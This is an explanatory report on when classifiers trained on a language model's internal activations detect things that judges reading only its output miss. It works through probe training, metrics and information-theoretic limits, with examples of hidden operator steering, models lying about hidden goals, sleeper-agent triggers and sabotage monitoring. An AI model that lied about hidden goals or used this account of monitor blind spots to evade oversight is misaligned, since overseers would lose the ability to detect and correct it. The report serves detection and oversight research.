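# What classifiers on a language model's activations detect that judges of its output miss

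## What a judge of the text sees and what a classifier on activations sees

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, that do not appear in the text. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained small classifiers, known as probes, on the activations of neural networks to find out what information a network carries at a given point. They first probed for grammatical features, such as parts of speech. More recently, they have trained probes to detect things that matter for supervising a model, such as whether it has just stated a falsehood that it had the evidence to recognise.

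In most supervision of language models, a person or a second model judges the output without looking at the activations. This report calls that reader an output judge, and calls any classifier that takes inputs from inside the model, including a probe, an internal classifier. The detection gap is the internal classifier's score minus the judge's score when both label the same cases and researchers score them with the same metric. The gap is sometimes large and sometimes absent.

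Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant, built on a language model, which of two phones to buy. In the steered run, the operator's system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation and are hidden from the customer) tells the model to favour brand A whenever it can find a reason. In the plain run, the system prompt only asks for short answers. Both runs end in the sentence "I'd take phone A, because its battery lasts longer." A judge who reads only that sentence can't tell the runs apart, so no judge can beat 50% on a balanced set of such pairs. This is the text-only ceiling, the best accuracy any reader could reach from the text alone. A classifier on the model's activations gets different inputs from the two runs, because the model computed its answer from different instructions.

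Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built real pairs of this kind in *Telling FIBS*. They compared two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, and their probe still separated the lies from the honest denials almost perfectly.

### From token to text

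Take the token "battery" in the phone answer and follow it through a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The model starts from the token's embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that it learned for that token in training. This list is the beginning of the residual stream at that position, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write layer $\ell$ as

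$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling steps. Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, Attn is the attention module, and MLP is a small feed-forward network that transforms each position separately. Since the layers only ever add, the vector after the last layer is the embedding plus everything that the layers wrote along the way.

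Attention moves information between positions, which is how the hidden instruction reaches "battery". Each attention head multiplies the residual vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token so far, divides by a constant, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The tokens "favour brand A" appear before "battery" only in the steered run, so their values enter the average only in that run. The vectors at "battery" therefore differ between the steered and plain runs, even though the token is the same.

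The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in the KV cache. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, the cache takes 136 KB per token, while a single residual vector of 2,560 numbers takes 5 KB. The paper also shows that the cache adds no information to the residual stream, because keys and values are fixed projections of the residual vectors. Recomputing them gave bit-identical results in ordinary attention layers (layers that attend only over a sliding window also need the token's place in the window to recover the keys). But a classifier on the KV cache gets all the layers and all the earlier positions at once, while a simple probe reads one vector from one layer at one position.

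After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual vector by a vocabulary matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. It then appends the new token and repeats the process.

The text records only which token the model chose at each step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, that is at most 17 bits per token. One residual vector in Gemma 3-4B takes up 40,960 bits, and the model produces a new one after each of its 34 layers. Much of that may be useless for the questions we care about, but a judge that reads only the text sees none of it, nor does it see the cache or the probabilities of the words the model nearly chose.

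The losses happen in stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) puts the order into an inequality. Let $Z$ be the label one wants to recover, $R$ the final residual vector, $S$ the logits of the candidate answers and $\hat Z$ the answer with the highest logit. Then

$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat Z),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the quantity on the right of the bar. Each quantity is a function of the one before it, so information can drop out on the way and cannot come back in. The same paper gives a small example in which everything drops out at the last step. The label is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the two logits are $(0, Z-2)$, that is, $(0,-2)$ or $(0,-1)$. The model's top answer is always the first one, so the answer is worthless as evidence. The second logit still gives the label away exactly.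 In probabilities, the model prefers its first answer by 88% to 12% in one case and by 73% to 27% in the other.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured these stages in models that take an image and a question. They showed a model a scene of coloured shapes and asked whether the scene contained a certain object, requiring a one-word answer. Then they trained linear classifiers to recover facts about the scene from what the model had computed just before that word. The balanced accuracies (averaged over the classes, so that common ones do not dominate) for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, were as follows.

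| Input to the classifier | Colour of the object | Type of noise added to the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Top 30–40 logits | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Best result with only 20 logits visible | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| The "yes" and "no" logits | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Chance | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The reply contains only one bit of information. The question sometimes named the colour, which helped the classifiers, but they also beat chance on attributes the question didn't mention. I read the table mostly as a warning about comparisons, because a few dozen logits contain almost all the colour information that can be recovered from the residual stream. A detector with access to the model's internals can look much better than a reader of the text but barely better than someone with access to the logits.

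### Training a probe

Training a probe leaves the model itself unchanged. A researcher runs the model on texts whose labels are known, say 1 for runs with the hidden instruction and 0 for runs without it. For each text the researcher records the residual vector $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and then fits a classifier to the pairs of vector and label. The usual choice is logistic regression,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

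where $p$ is the estimated probability of label 1. The vector $w$ holds one weight per activation and $b$ shifts the whole score up or down. Fitting means adjusting $w$ and $b$ until the known labels are as probable as possible. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), since a residual vector has thousands of entries and a probe with few training cases could otherwise memorise them.

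Suppose an activation vector had two numbers. Steered runs scatter around the point $(2, 1)$ and plain runs around $(0, 2)$, both in a bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two kinds of run are equally common. With enough data, logistic regression converges to $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. A new run with activations $(1.5, 1.0)$ scores $2 \times 1.5 - 1.0 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82, so the probe classifies it as steered. A run at $(0.5, 1.5)$ scores $-1.0$, which gives 0.27. The midpoint between the clouds, $(1, 1.5)$, scores zero, which gives 0.5. In this example $w$ is the centre of the steered cloud minus the centre of the plain one, and some researchers skip the fitting and use that difference of means directly. The two methods give different values of $w$ when some activations vary much more than others.

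To train a probe on a real model, researchers must choose which layers and tokens to read. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trains a probe at every layer on the last token of the response, reasoning that the model has committed itself by then. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses only layer 20 and averages over all the response tokens except the final five. Averaging can pick up a signal that is spread over the whole answer, but it also picks up other properties of the response. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a few components dominated the averaged activations, and the largest tracked the length of the response. If deceptive answers are longer, a probe trained on such averages could do well by measuring length.

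A probe has to be tested on cases that are neither in its training data nor nearly identical to cases that are. Ten questions about one image are nearly the same case, so Fedzechkina and colleagues kept all the queries about an image on the same side of the split between training and test. *Confidently Deceptive* groups its data by scenario for the same reason. The layer also has to be chosen without the test data, because picking the layer with the highest test score partly fits the probe to the test.

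A linear probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activations. No straight line can separate cases where exactly one of two activation values is high from cases where both or neither are. A nonlinear classifier, such as a small neural network with a hidden layer, can learn a curved boundary that does. Other classifiers combine activations from many tokens, in case the signal appears mid-sentence, or from many layers, in case no single layer carries all of it. The most flexible probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained is a small transformer that reads six layers across the last user and assistant turns. This flexibility makes a probe's results harder to interpret, as discussed below.

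### Asking a judge

A judge of text can be a person with written instructions or a model with a prompt and a rule for turning its reply into a number. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave their judges the transcript of an AI agent's work up to a certain step and asked for a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), who study judges of text quality, describe several other rules in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. The simplest asks for a rating from 1 to 5 and uses the reply as the score. Another, G-Eval, averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge puts 50% on a 3, 30% on a 4 and 20% on a 5, G-Eval gives 3.7 where the simplest rule would give 3, so two texts that would have tied can get different scores.

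A judge can also compare two texts and choose one. Model judges tend to favour either the first text or the second, regardless of content. Maiya and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities, which corrects the bias as long as it is about equally strong in each order.

The material a judge is given matters at least as much as the wording of its question. Judging the phone answers becomes trivial if the judge can read the system prompt, because the prompt contains the instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld both the system prompt and the agent's reasoning from their judges. This is a sensible test of whether actions alone reveal sabotage, but the task is harder than that of a company monitoring its own model with access to the full log. A claim that a probe beats a judge is incomplete unless it lists what the judge could read.

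### Putting both on one scale

Accuracy is the share of cases that a detector labels correctly, and it is only meaningful compared with chance. Guessing gets 50% with two equally common classes and 20% with five. Accuracy is nearly useless when one class is much more common than the others. If one run in a hundred is steered, a detector that labels every run as unsteered is right 99% of the time.

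AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two steered runs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two plain runs score 0.7 and 0.2. The steered run scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does a judge who gives identical scores to identical texts, because every pairing is then a tie. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the positive cases are or on a threshold for raising an alarm.

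Anyone who deploys a detector has to set a threshold, though, and false alarms waste time. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures how well the detector works when false alarms are limited. Evaluators set the threshold so that only a small share of harmless cases, often 1%, score above it. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector catches at that threshold.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. The two-number probe from the phone example has an accuracy of 87% and an AUROC of 0.94, but it catches only 46% of the steered runs when false alarms are held to 1%, which requires flagging only runs with $p$ above 0.94. With 5% false alarms, it catches 72%. The probe for hidden-goal denials in *Telling FIBS* reached an AUROC of 99.5%, caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues had set the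 threshold beforehand on data resembling the training set, so they measured the 3% rate on new material rather than choosing it. That is the harder test in practice, because nobody can readjust the threshold on cases whose labels are still unknown.

### Decodable and used

A probe that does well on unseen cases shows that activations contain information about the label that the probe can decode. It does not show that the model used this information to produce its output. Reviews of probing repeatedly make this point, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). One reason the model might not use the information, according to Barez and colleagues, is that a vector can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

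The phone example has this weakness. Once "favour brand A" is in the context, attention can carry traces of it into every later vector, whether or not it changes the recommendation. A probe trained to separate runs with the instruction from runs without it might fire just as strongly when the model ignored the instruction and based its recommendation on the battery. Such a probe detects that the instruction was present, but its training labels contained no information about whether the instruction had any influence.

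A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a classifier for grammatical category that may instead be detecting word identity, because most words belong to one category most of the time. *Confidently Deceptive* reports that, for one of its two models, changing the prompt while holding the label fixed moved the probe's score as much as changing the label did. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses a further risk with flexible classifiers, which is that a complex probe may compute the label itself from features the model never uses for that purpose. This is a good reason to try a linear probe first.

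To find out whether the model uses the information, one has to interfere with it. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, deletes the probe's direction from the activations and lets the model carry on:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

With $w = (2,-1)$, removing the component along $w$ moves the steered run from $(1.5, 1.0)$ to $(0.7, 1.4)$. After this treatment, $w \cdot \tilde h$ is zero for every run, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. If the recommendation now changes, something along $w$ was helping to produce it. If the recommendation stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the information may also be stored elsewhere in the model. Activation patching instead transplants the component along $w$ from a steered run into a plain one and checks whether the answer shifts towards brand A.

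Decodability may be enough for an alarm. Barez and colleagues make this argument with sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Researchers computed a single direction from pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. None of these prompts contained the trigger, yet the direction picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. The researchers' explanation is that triggered and normal activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. That separation helps an alarm, but it leaves unclear what this particular direction represents.

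## Where information missing from the text can come from

A classifier on activations can beat a judge only by using something that the judge lacks or overlooks. To see what that could be, write $X$ for everything the model reads before it starts writing (system prompt, question, any images), $Y$ for the text it writes, $\theta$ for its weights, and $H$, which stood for uncertainty above, for all the activations it computes along the way. Then

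$$H = f(X, Y; \theta).$$

A language model's output is random only because the model samples each token, and the sampled token becomes part of $Y$. The sampling affects later activations only through that token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. Anyone who has the prompt, the text and the weights can therefore recover $H$, apart from small rounding differences, by running the model once over the finished text.

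So in ordinary sampling, activations contain nothing that prompt, text and weights together do not. Let $Z$ be the label to recover, such as whether the hidden instruction was there, and let $I(Z;R)$ be the mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, holds that computing on data cannot raise its mutual information with anything else. It follows that

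$$I(Z;H) \le I(Z;X,Y,\theta) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X \mid Y) + I(Z;\theta \mid X,Y).$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the information in the text, the information the prompt adds to the text, and the information the weights add to both. A judge who reads only the text can miss what the prompt and the weights add, and can also fail to use all the information in the text. A fourth possible source of a detection gap is somebody editing the activations while the model is writing. $H$ is then no longer a function of $X$, $Y$ and $\theta$, so the inequality no longer applies.

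In the phone example the text reveals nothing about the instruction, and the prompt supplies the whole bit.

### The text-only ceiling

Most real cases lie between identical texts and obvious ones. Suppose a model writes in one of two equally likely modes, with or without some hidden instruction. With the instruction, it produces texts of type A 60% of the time and type B 40% of the time. Without it, the shares are 40% and 60%. The best possible reader guesses "instruction" for type A and "no instruction" for type B, and is right 60% of the time. In general, for two equally likely modes with text distributions $P_1$ and $P_0$,

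$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \lvert P_1(y) - P_0(y)\rvert\right),$$

which here is $(1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6$.

A judge who scores 50% on these texts could reach 60% by reading better, but any higher score requires information from outside the text. If an internal classifier scores 85%, at least 25 points of its 35-point lead come from the prompt, the weights or an intervention. The other 10 could come from the text or from those same sources, since a classifier that uses information about the prompt doesn't need the textual details the judge missed.

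The ceiling on a judge's accuracy depends on how much text the judge gets. A judge who sees five independent answers from the same mode and goes with the majority type is right 68% of the time. In practice, nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, so researchers can only find a lower bound on the ceiling, by training the best text classifier they can.

### Context the judge did not see

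The inequality limits what activations can contain, but it doesn't guarantee that they contain the prompt. Many operations inside a transformer discard information, so two different prompts could in principle produce the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights, two different token sequences give different residual vectors at the last position with probability one. They also proved that this remains true after any finite number of gradient-descent steps.

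The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two sequences different vectors. In their construction, an attention head copies the first token at which the sequences differ.

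They also made around 5 billion comparisons between the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts in trained models and found no collisions. Their algorithm SIPIT recovers a prompt from the activations of one layer. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the recorded vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token that GPT-2 Small had read, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions. The theorem implies that the last vector alone is enough to determine the prompt, but nobody has shown how to invert it efficiently.

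The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. The rounding seems to matter little, since *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 or Qwen models either, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that anyone who stores activations or a KV cache stores a functionally lossless copy of the user's input. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to the model's output probabilities. If that extension holds, a judge who could see the full next-token distribution could, in principle, also recover the system prompt.

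The experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues with yes-or-no questions about images shows how much context a model's activations can hold beyond its short answer. Linear probes on the residual stream also recovered the colours, sizes and materials of background objects with near-maximum accuracy, although none of the questions were about them. These details were visible in the image, but a reader could not have learned them from the one-word reply.

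A gap caused by unseen context is also the easiest to explain, and it disappears when the judge gets the missing material and uses it well. The same is true when a judge sees only part of $Y$, such as the final answer without the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), because the hidden reasoning is then also unseen context.

### Facts about the particular model

Even if the judge of the phone answers can read the system prompt, the prompt and the answer don't show whether the model would have recommended phone A anyway, because that depends on the model's weights. One could find out by running the same model with the plain prompt, but the judge can't do that from the transcript.

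A model's beliefs can also be missing from the text. When two models give the same denial in the same conversation and only one of them is lying, as in the pairs that Hollinsworth and colleagues built, the difference lies in the weights $\theta$. A model organism, which researchers deliberately train to have a known trait, also differs in its weights from the model it was trained from.

When all the cases come from one fixed model, the weights are constant, so $I(Z;\theta \mid X,Y)$ is zero. Whether the model believes a given claim is then a fixed function of the prompt and text, though perhaps one too complicated to work out in full. A judge who had studied enough labelled examples from that model might learn part of the function, so a gap of this kind may only hold against judges who don't know the model.

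Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which language models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. They found that some of these labels could be partly predicted from simple features of the input. One three-class label measured how strongly Llama-3-70B held on to a known fact when the prompt contradicted it. Given worked examples, the model predicted this label with 46% accuracy. A linear probe scored 50% using only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", from before any layer had processed them. These embeddings contained no information about the conflict in the prompt. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up simple properties of the names, such as how common they are.

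They require any claim of privileged access to rest on a label that depends on something in the activations that nobody can recover from the input. A label computed from activations doesn't necessarily meet this requirement, so a probe's success in predicting it may be weak evidence that the activations contain information missing from the input.

### Information in the text that the judge does not use

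Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a text, but any actual judge has limits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could break the code, so the encrypted message has exactly as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain one, even though it is useless to everyone else.

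They replace mutual information with a quantity that depends on the reader. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction rules that a reader can apply. Each rule $g$ turns an input $r$ into a probability $g[r](z)$ for each label $z$. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average log loss under the best rule available,

$$L_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid R) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 g[R](Z)\big],$$

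and the usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over predicting without the input:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Z) = L_{\mathcal V}(Z) - L_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid R).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With fewer rules it can be much smaller, and the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Decrypting a message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it raises the usable information for a reader who can't decrypt it themselves.

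A language model can do the same. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the opening and closing of an answer follow different spelling conventions, one British and one American, in random order. Without the instruction, both follow the same convention, chosen at random. The text fully determines whether the instruction was present, so the text-only ceiling is 100%. But a judge who weighs each spelling cue separately and adds up the weights has zero usable information, because British spelling is equally common with and without the instruction, in both the opening and the closing. If a model reading the text computes, in one of its layers, a number that is high when the two conventions match, a linear probe on that number recovers the full bit. The model adds no information to the text, but it compares the two conventions, which the judge does not do.

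V-information therefore suits a gap that arises from poor reading. A judge and a probe are both limited readers with different rules, and the probe works from text that the model has already processed. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as relative to the observer and notes that its value on a single case can be negative, when the reader would have predicted better without the input. Xu and colleagues keep the average from going negative by letting the reader ignore the input. A judge with a fixed prompt doesn't have that option, so it can do worse on average than it would without the text, for example if it takes confident writing as a sign of honesty.

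The same idea settled an argument about probes for grammar. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the data-processing inequality to BERT, an early language model that reads whole sentences. They proved that BERT's vectors can't reveal more about a word's part of speech than the sentence itself does. They concluded that probing a model for grammar is pointless if the goal is to measure mutual information. But their measurements didn't behave like mutual information. In theory, BERT's vectors contain everything that fastText vectors do, since fastText vectors ignore the rest of the sentence. Yet in Finnish, 0.25 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained after their best probe had read BERT's vectors, compared with 0.19 after it had read fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to limited training data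 and called for a proper account of how easy information is to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) later gave one in which information depends by definition on the amount of data, and the data-processing inequality fails there too.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) drew the opposite conclusion from the same proof, that mutual information was the wrong thing to measure. A unique serial number for each sentence would have the same mutual information with every property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do. Similarly, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues does not guarantee that a linear probe will find a given fact about the prompt. Two different prompts may always lead to different vectors, but in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was only 0.001 apart.

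Hewitt and colleagues also proposed a way to measure what activations add to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline features and another on the baseline features together with the activations, then subtract the first score from the second. With text features as the baseline, the difference shows how much the activations improve the score, but not why. The improvement could come from the hidden prompt or from a property of the text that the chosen features leave out.

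Such properties can be very simple. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusion of a logical argument and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.818 on arguments with a new structure. A classifier using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, reached 0.947. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which were visible in the text. If a judge had overlooked them, the probe would have outperformed the judge, and the model would have seemed to have knowledge that its answer didn't show.

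### Interventions on the activations

In activation steering, somebody adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$\tilde h_t = F(\tilde h_{<t}, y_t; \theta) + \lambda v.$$

Here $F$ is the model's ordinary computation at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token there, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The activations now also depend on $v$, which may not appear in the prompt, the text or the weights. A steered run and an ordinary run could have the same prompt and happen to produce the same text. A classifier on the recorded activations could then tell the runs apart, but a judge with the complete log and a copy of the model could only guess which was steered.

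Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that when a vector is added to a model's activations, almost surely no prompt, however unusual, produces the resulting activations. The possible prompts are countable, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector almost surely moves the activations off all of these points. This also holds for vectors computed as a difference of means. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's activations at one position almost surely fails to match them at the next. When Mishra and colleagues used SIPIT to search for prompts that matched steered activations, it found none.

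This makes steering a doubtful way to produce test cases for a detector. If researchers create "deceptive" examples by steering, a classifier may learn to detect that the activations are unnatural, which tells us little about deception that arises without steering. Singh and colleagues saw a related confusion when they asked models to report whether a concept had been injected into their activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often detected real injections, but they also reported injections when the researchers had only told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept.

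### Recorded and re-read activations

Researchers can save the activations while the model writes, or they can feed the finished text to a model later, without the original prompt. In the second case

$$H' = f(\varnothing, Y; \theta'),$$

where $\theta'$ are the weights of the model that reads. If the same model reads all the texts, $H'$ depends only on $Y$, so $I(Z;H') \le I(Z;Y)$ and the text-only ceiling applies to every classifier on $H'$. Re-reading can make information in the text easier to use, but it can't bring back anything that the text lacks. If each text goes back to the model that wrote it, however, the weights differ from case to case and can give the label away.

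| Source of the gap | Recorded during writing | Re-read with the prompt, by the model that wrote the text | Re-read without the prompt, by one model for all texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen context | available | available | only its traces in the text |
| Facts about the particular model | available | available | only their traces in the text |
| Unused information in the text | available | available | available |
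| Intervention on activations | available | only its traces in the text | only its traces in the text |

The two kinds of activations support different claims. In the example with text types A and B, a probe on recorded activations could reach 100%, while a probe on re-read activations can reach at most 60%. That ceiling isn't always low. Villuri and colleagues also had a small model check logical conclusions, and it answered YES every time, while a probe on its activations identified most of the valid ones. The premises and conclusion together determine validity, so the ceiling there was 100%, and a perfect reader could have judged every conclusion correctly without a probe.

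### An example: sampling temperature

The model divides its logits by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities, so a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. This happens after the last layer, so the temperature can influence later activations only through the tokens it helps to choose, and $I(T;H \mid X,Y,\theta) = 0$. If two runs of a model on the same prompt use different temperatures but choose the same tokens, their activations are the same, and no classifier on those activations can beat chance at telling which run used which temperature. A hidden instruction, by contrast, changes the activations even when the model chooses the same tokens.

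A classifier on activations could still beat a judge at guessing the sampling temperature. Suppose that at some step the model gives one token 80% and another 20% at $T = 1$. The more likely token gets 94% at $T = 0.5$ and 67% at $T = 2$, so a single choice allows at most 64% accuracy in telling these two temperatures apart. Over 100 independent steps like this, the model picks the less likely token about 6 times at the low temperature and about 33 times at the high one, so counting those picks gives the right answer almost every time. But counting them requires knowing which token was less likely at each step. The activations contain the model's own probabilities, while a judge of the text has to guess them from how odd the words seem. A judge given the prompt and the model's token probabilities could do the same count and match the classifier.

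## How the gap is measured

Measuring a detection gap requires labelled cases, two detectors and a metric, and a careless choice of any of them can create a gap or hide one. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) made these choices more carefully than most in *Confidence Without Cause*, so their experiment is a good example. They studied whether irrelevant details in a physics problem affect a model's confidence. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object with a mass of 2 kg and a speed of 6 m/s, and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, correctly answers 36 joules whether the floor measures 10 or 80 square metres, so someone who reads only the answers sees no difference. But the probability it assigns to that answer is 2.8 times lower for the larger floor. The researchers trained a probe to predict which problems affect the model this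 way.

### Labels, cases and splits

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar built 155 families of four prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and used a computer algebra system to prove that the detail can't change the answer. They labeled a family sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer drops by at least 0.5 (a factor of about 1.65 in probability) from the first prompt to any of the other three. They chose this threshold using a pilot set of 30 families before training any probe, so they couldn't tune it to suit the probe.

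The source of the labels also affects the comparison, because labels produced by one kind of detector favour that kind. If a language model reads transcripts and labels some as deceptive, another language model that reads the same transcripts will tend to agree with it. Labels computed from activations, like those in the experiments that Singh and colleagues re-examined, favour a probe. The labels in the physics experiment come from the model's output probabilities, which may help any predictor that uses those probabilities.

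Both detectors then have to label the same cases. The main set had 140 families, but the researchers dropped five because their program couldn't parse the model's answers, and they compared all the predictors on the remaining 135. Similarly, if a judge refuses some questions and researchers leave those out for the judge only, they are comparing the detectors on different texts.

The probe takes the residual vector after layer 18 at the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered, averaged over the four prompts of a family. A deployed monitor would usually have only one prompt, since a user asks a question once. A separately tuned probe that uses a single prompt did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.760 for the averaged probe.

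The researchers trained the probe on 134 families, scored it on the one left out, and repeated this for every family. All four prompts of a family, along with any paraphrases, stayed on the same side of the split. The need to keep related cases together is even clearer when the cases are single tokens. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from every token of a model's written reasoning and labelled each activation by whether copying it into a run without reasoning produced the correct answer. One chain of reasoning gives a few hundred strongly correlated cases. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore split the data by question, so that no probe scored a chain it had trained on.

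Holding out families may still not be enough. In the physics experiment, 71% of the held-out families resembled a training family closely enough to share a cluster of templates. When the researchers held out a whole domain at a time, such as thermodynamics, the probe scored 0.750, but they could not distinguish this from its scores with shuffled labels (p = 0.37). So the probe may work only on problems similar to its training problems.

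*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, uses nested cross-validation. It splits each training set again and chooses the layer on the inner split, so the test data don't influence the choice. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar instead reported the best of 28 layers without adjusting for the selection, so their 0.760 is probably a little too high.

### Comparing the scores

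Suppose a classifier and a judge label the same 100 texts, with these results.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier right | 55 | 20 |
| Classifier wrong | 8 | 17 |

The classifier has an accuracy of 75% and the judge 63%, a gap of 12 points. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the 72 texts on which both were right or both were wrong, because those don't favour either detector. If the two were equally good, each of the other 28 texts would be as likely to go to the classifier as to the judge. The test statistic is

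$$\chi^2 = \frac{(20-8)^2}{20+8} = \frac{144}{28} \approx 5.1.$$

By chance alone, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and 5.1 about 2% of the time. With so few texts, one can also calculate the probability directly from coin flips. The probability that 28 fair flips split 20 to 8 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 3.6%.

The 95% interval for the gap is about 2 to 22 points. If the two detectors had labelled different sets of 100 texts with the same accuracies, the interval would be −1 to 25 and include zero. Testing both detectors on the same texts narrows the interval because they tend to fail on the same hard texts, and this shared difficulty cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other.

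AUROC depends on how cases rank against each other, so researchers can't count it text by text and use a paired bootstrap instead. In the physics experiment, this meant drawing 135 families at random with replacement, scoring both predictors on that draw, and recording the difference in AUROC. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The bootstrap draws whole families because four versions of a problem aren't independent observations. McNemar's test also assumes independent observations, so it exaggerates the evidence if the 100 texts answer only ten questions.

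Some of the predictors that Mishra, Sharma and Kumar compared in this way were the following.

| Predictor | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Probe on layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Classifier on the entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Comparison of the outputs for two versions of the problem | 0.668 |
| Word-count classifier on the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier on the chain of thought | 0.599 |
| Language model as judge, without examples | 0.480 |

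The probe leads the judge by 0.28. Its lead over the entropy classifier, which uses only the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, is 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. If the paper had compared the probe only with the judge, it would have reported a large gap without showing that a much simpler signal does about as well as the probe.

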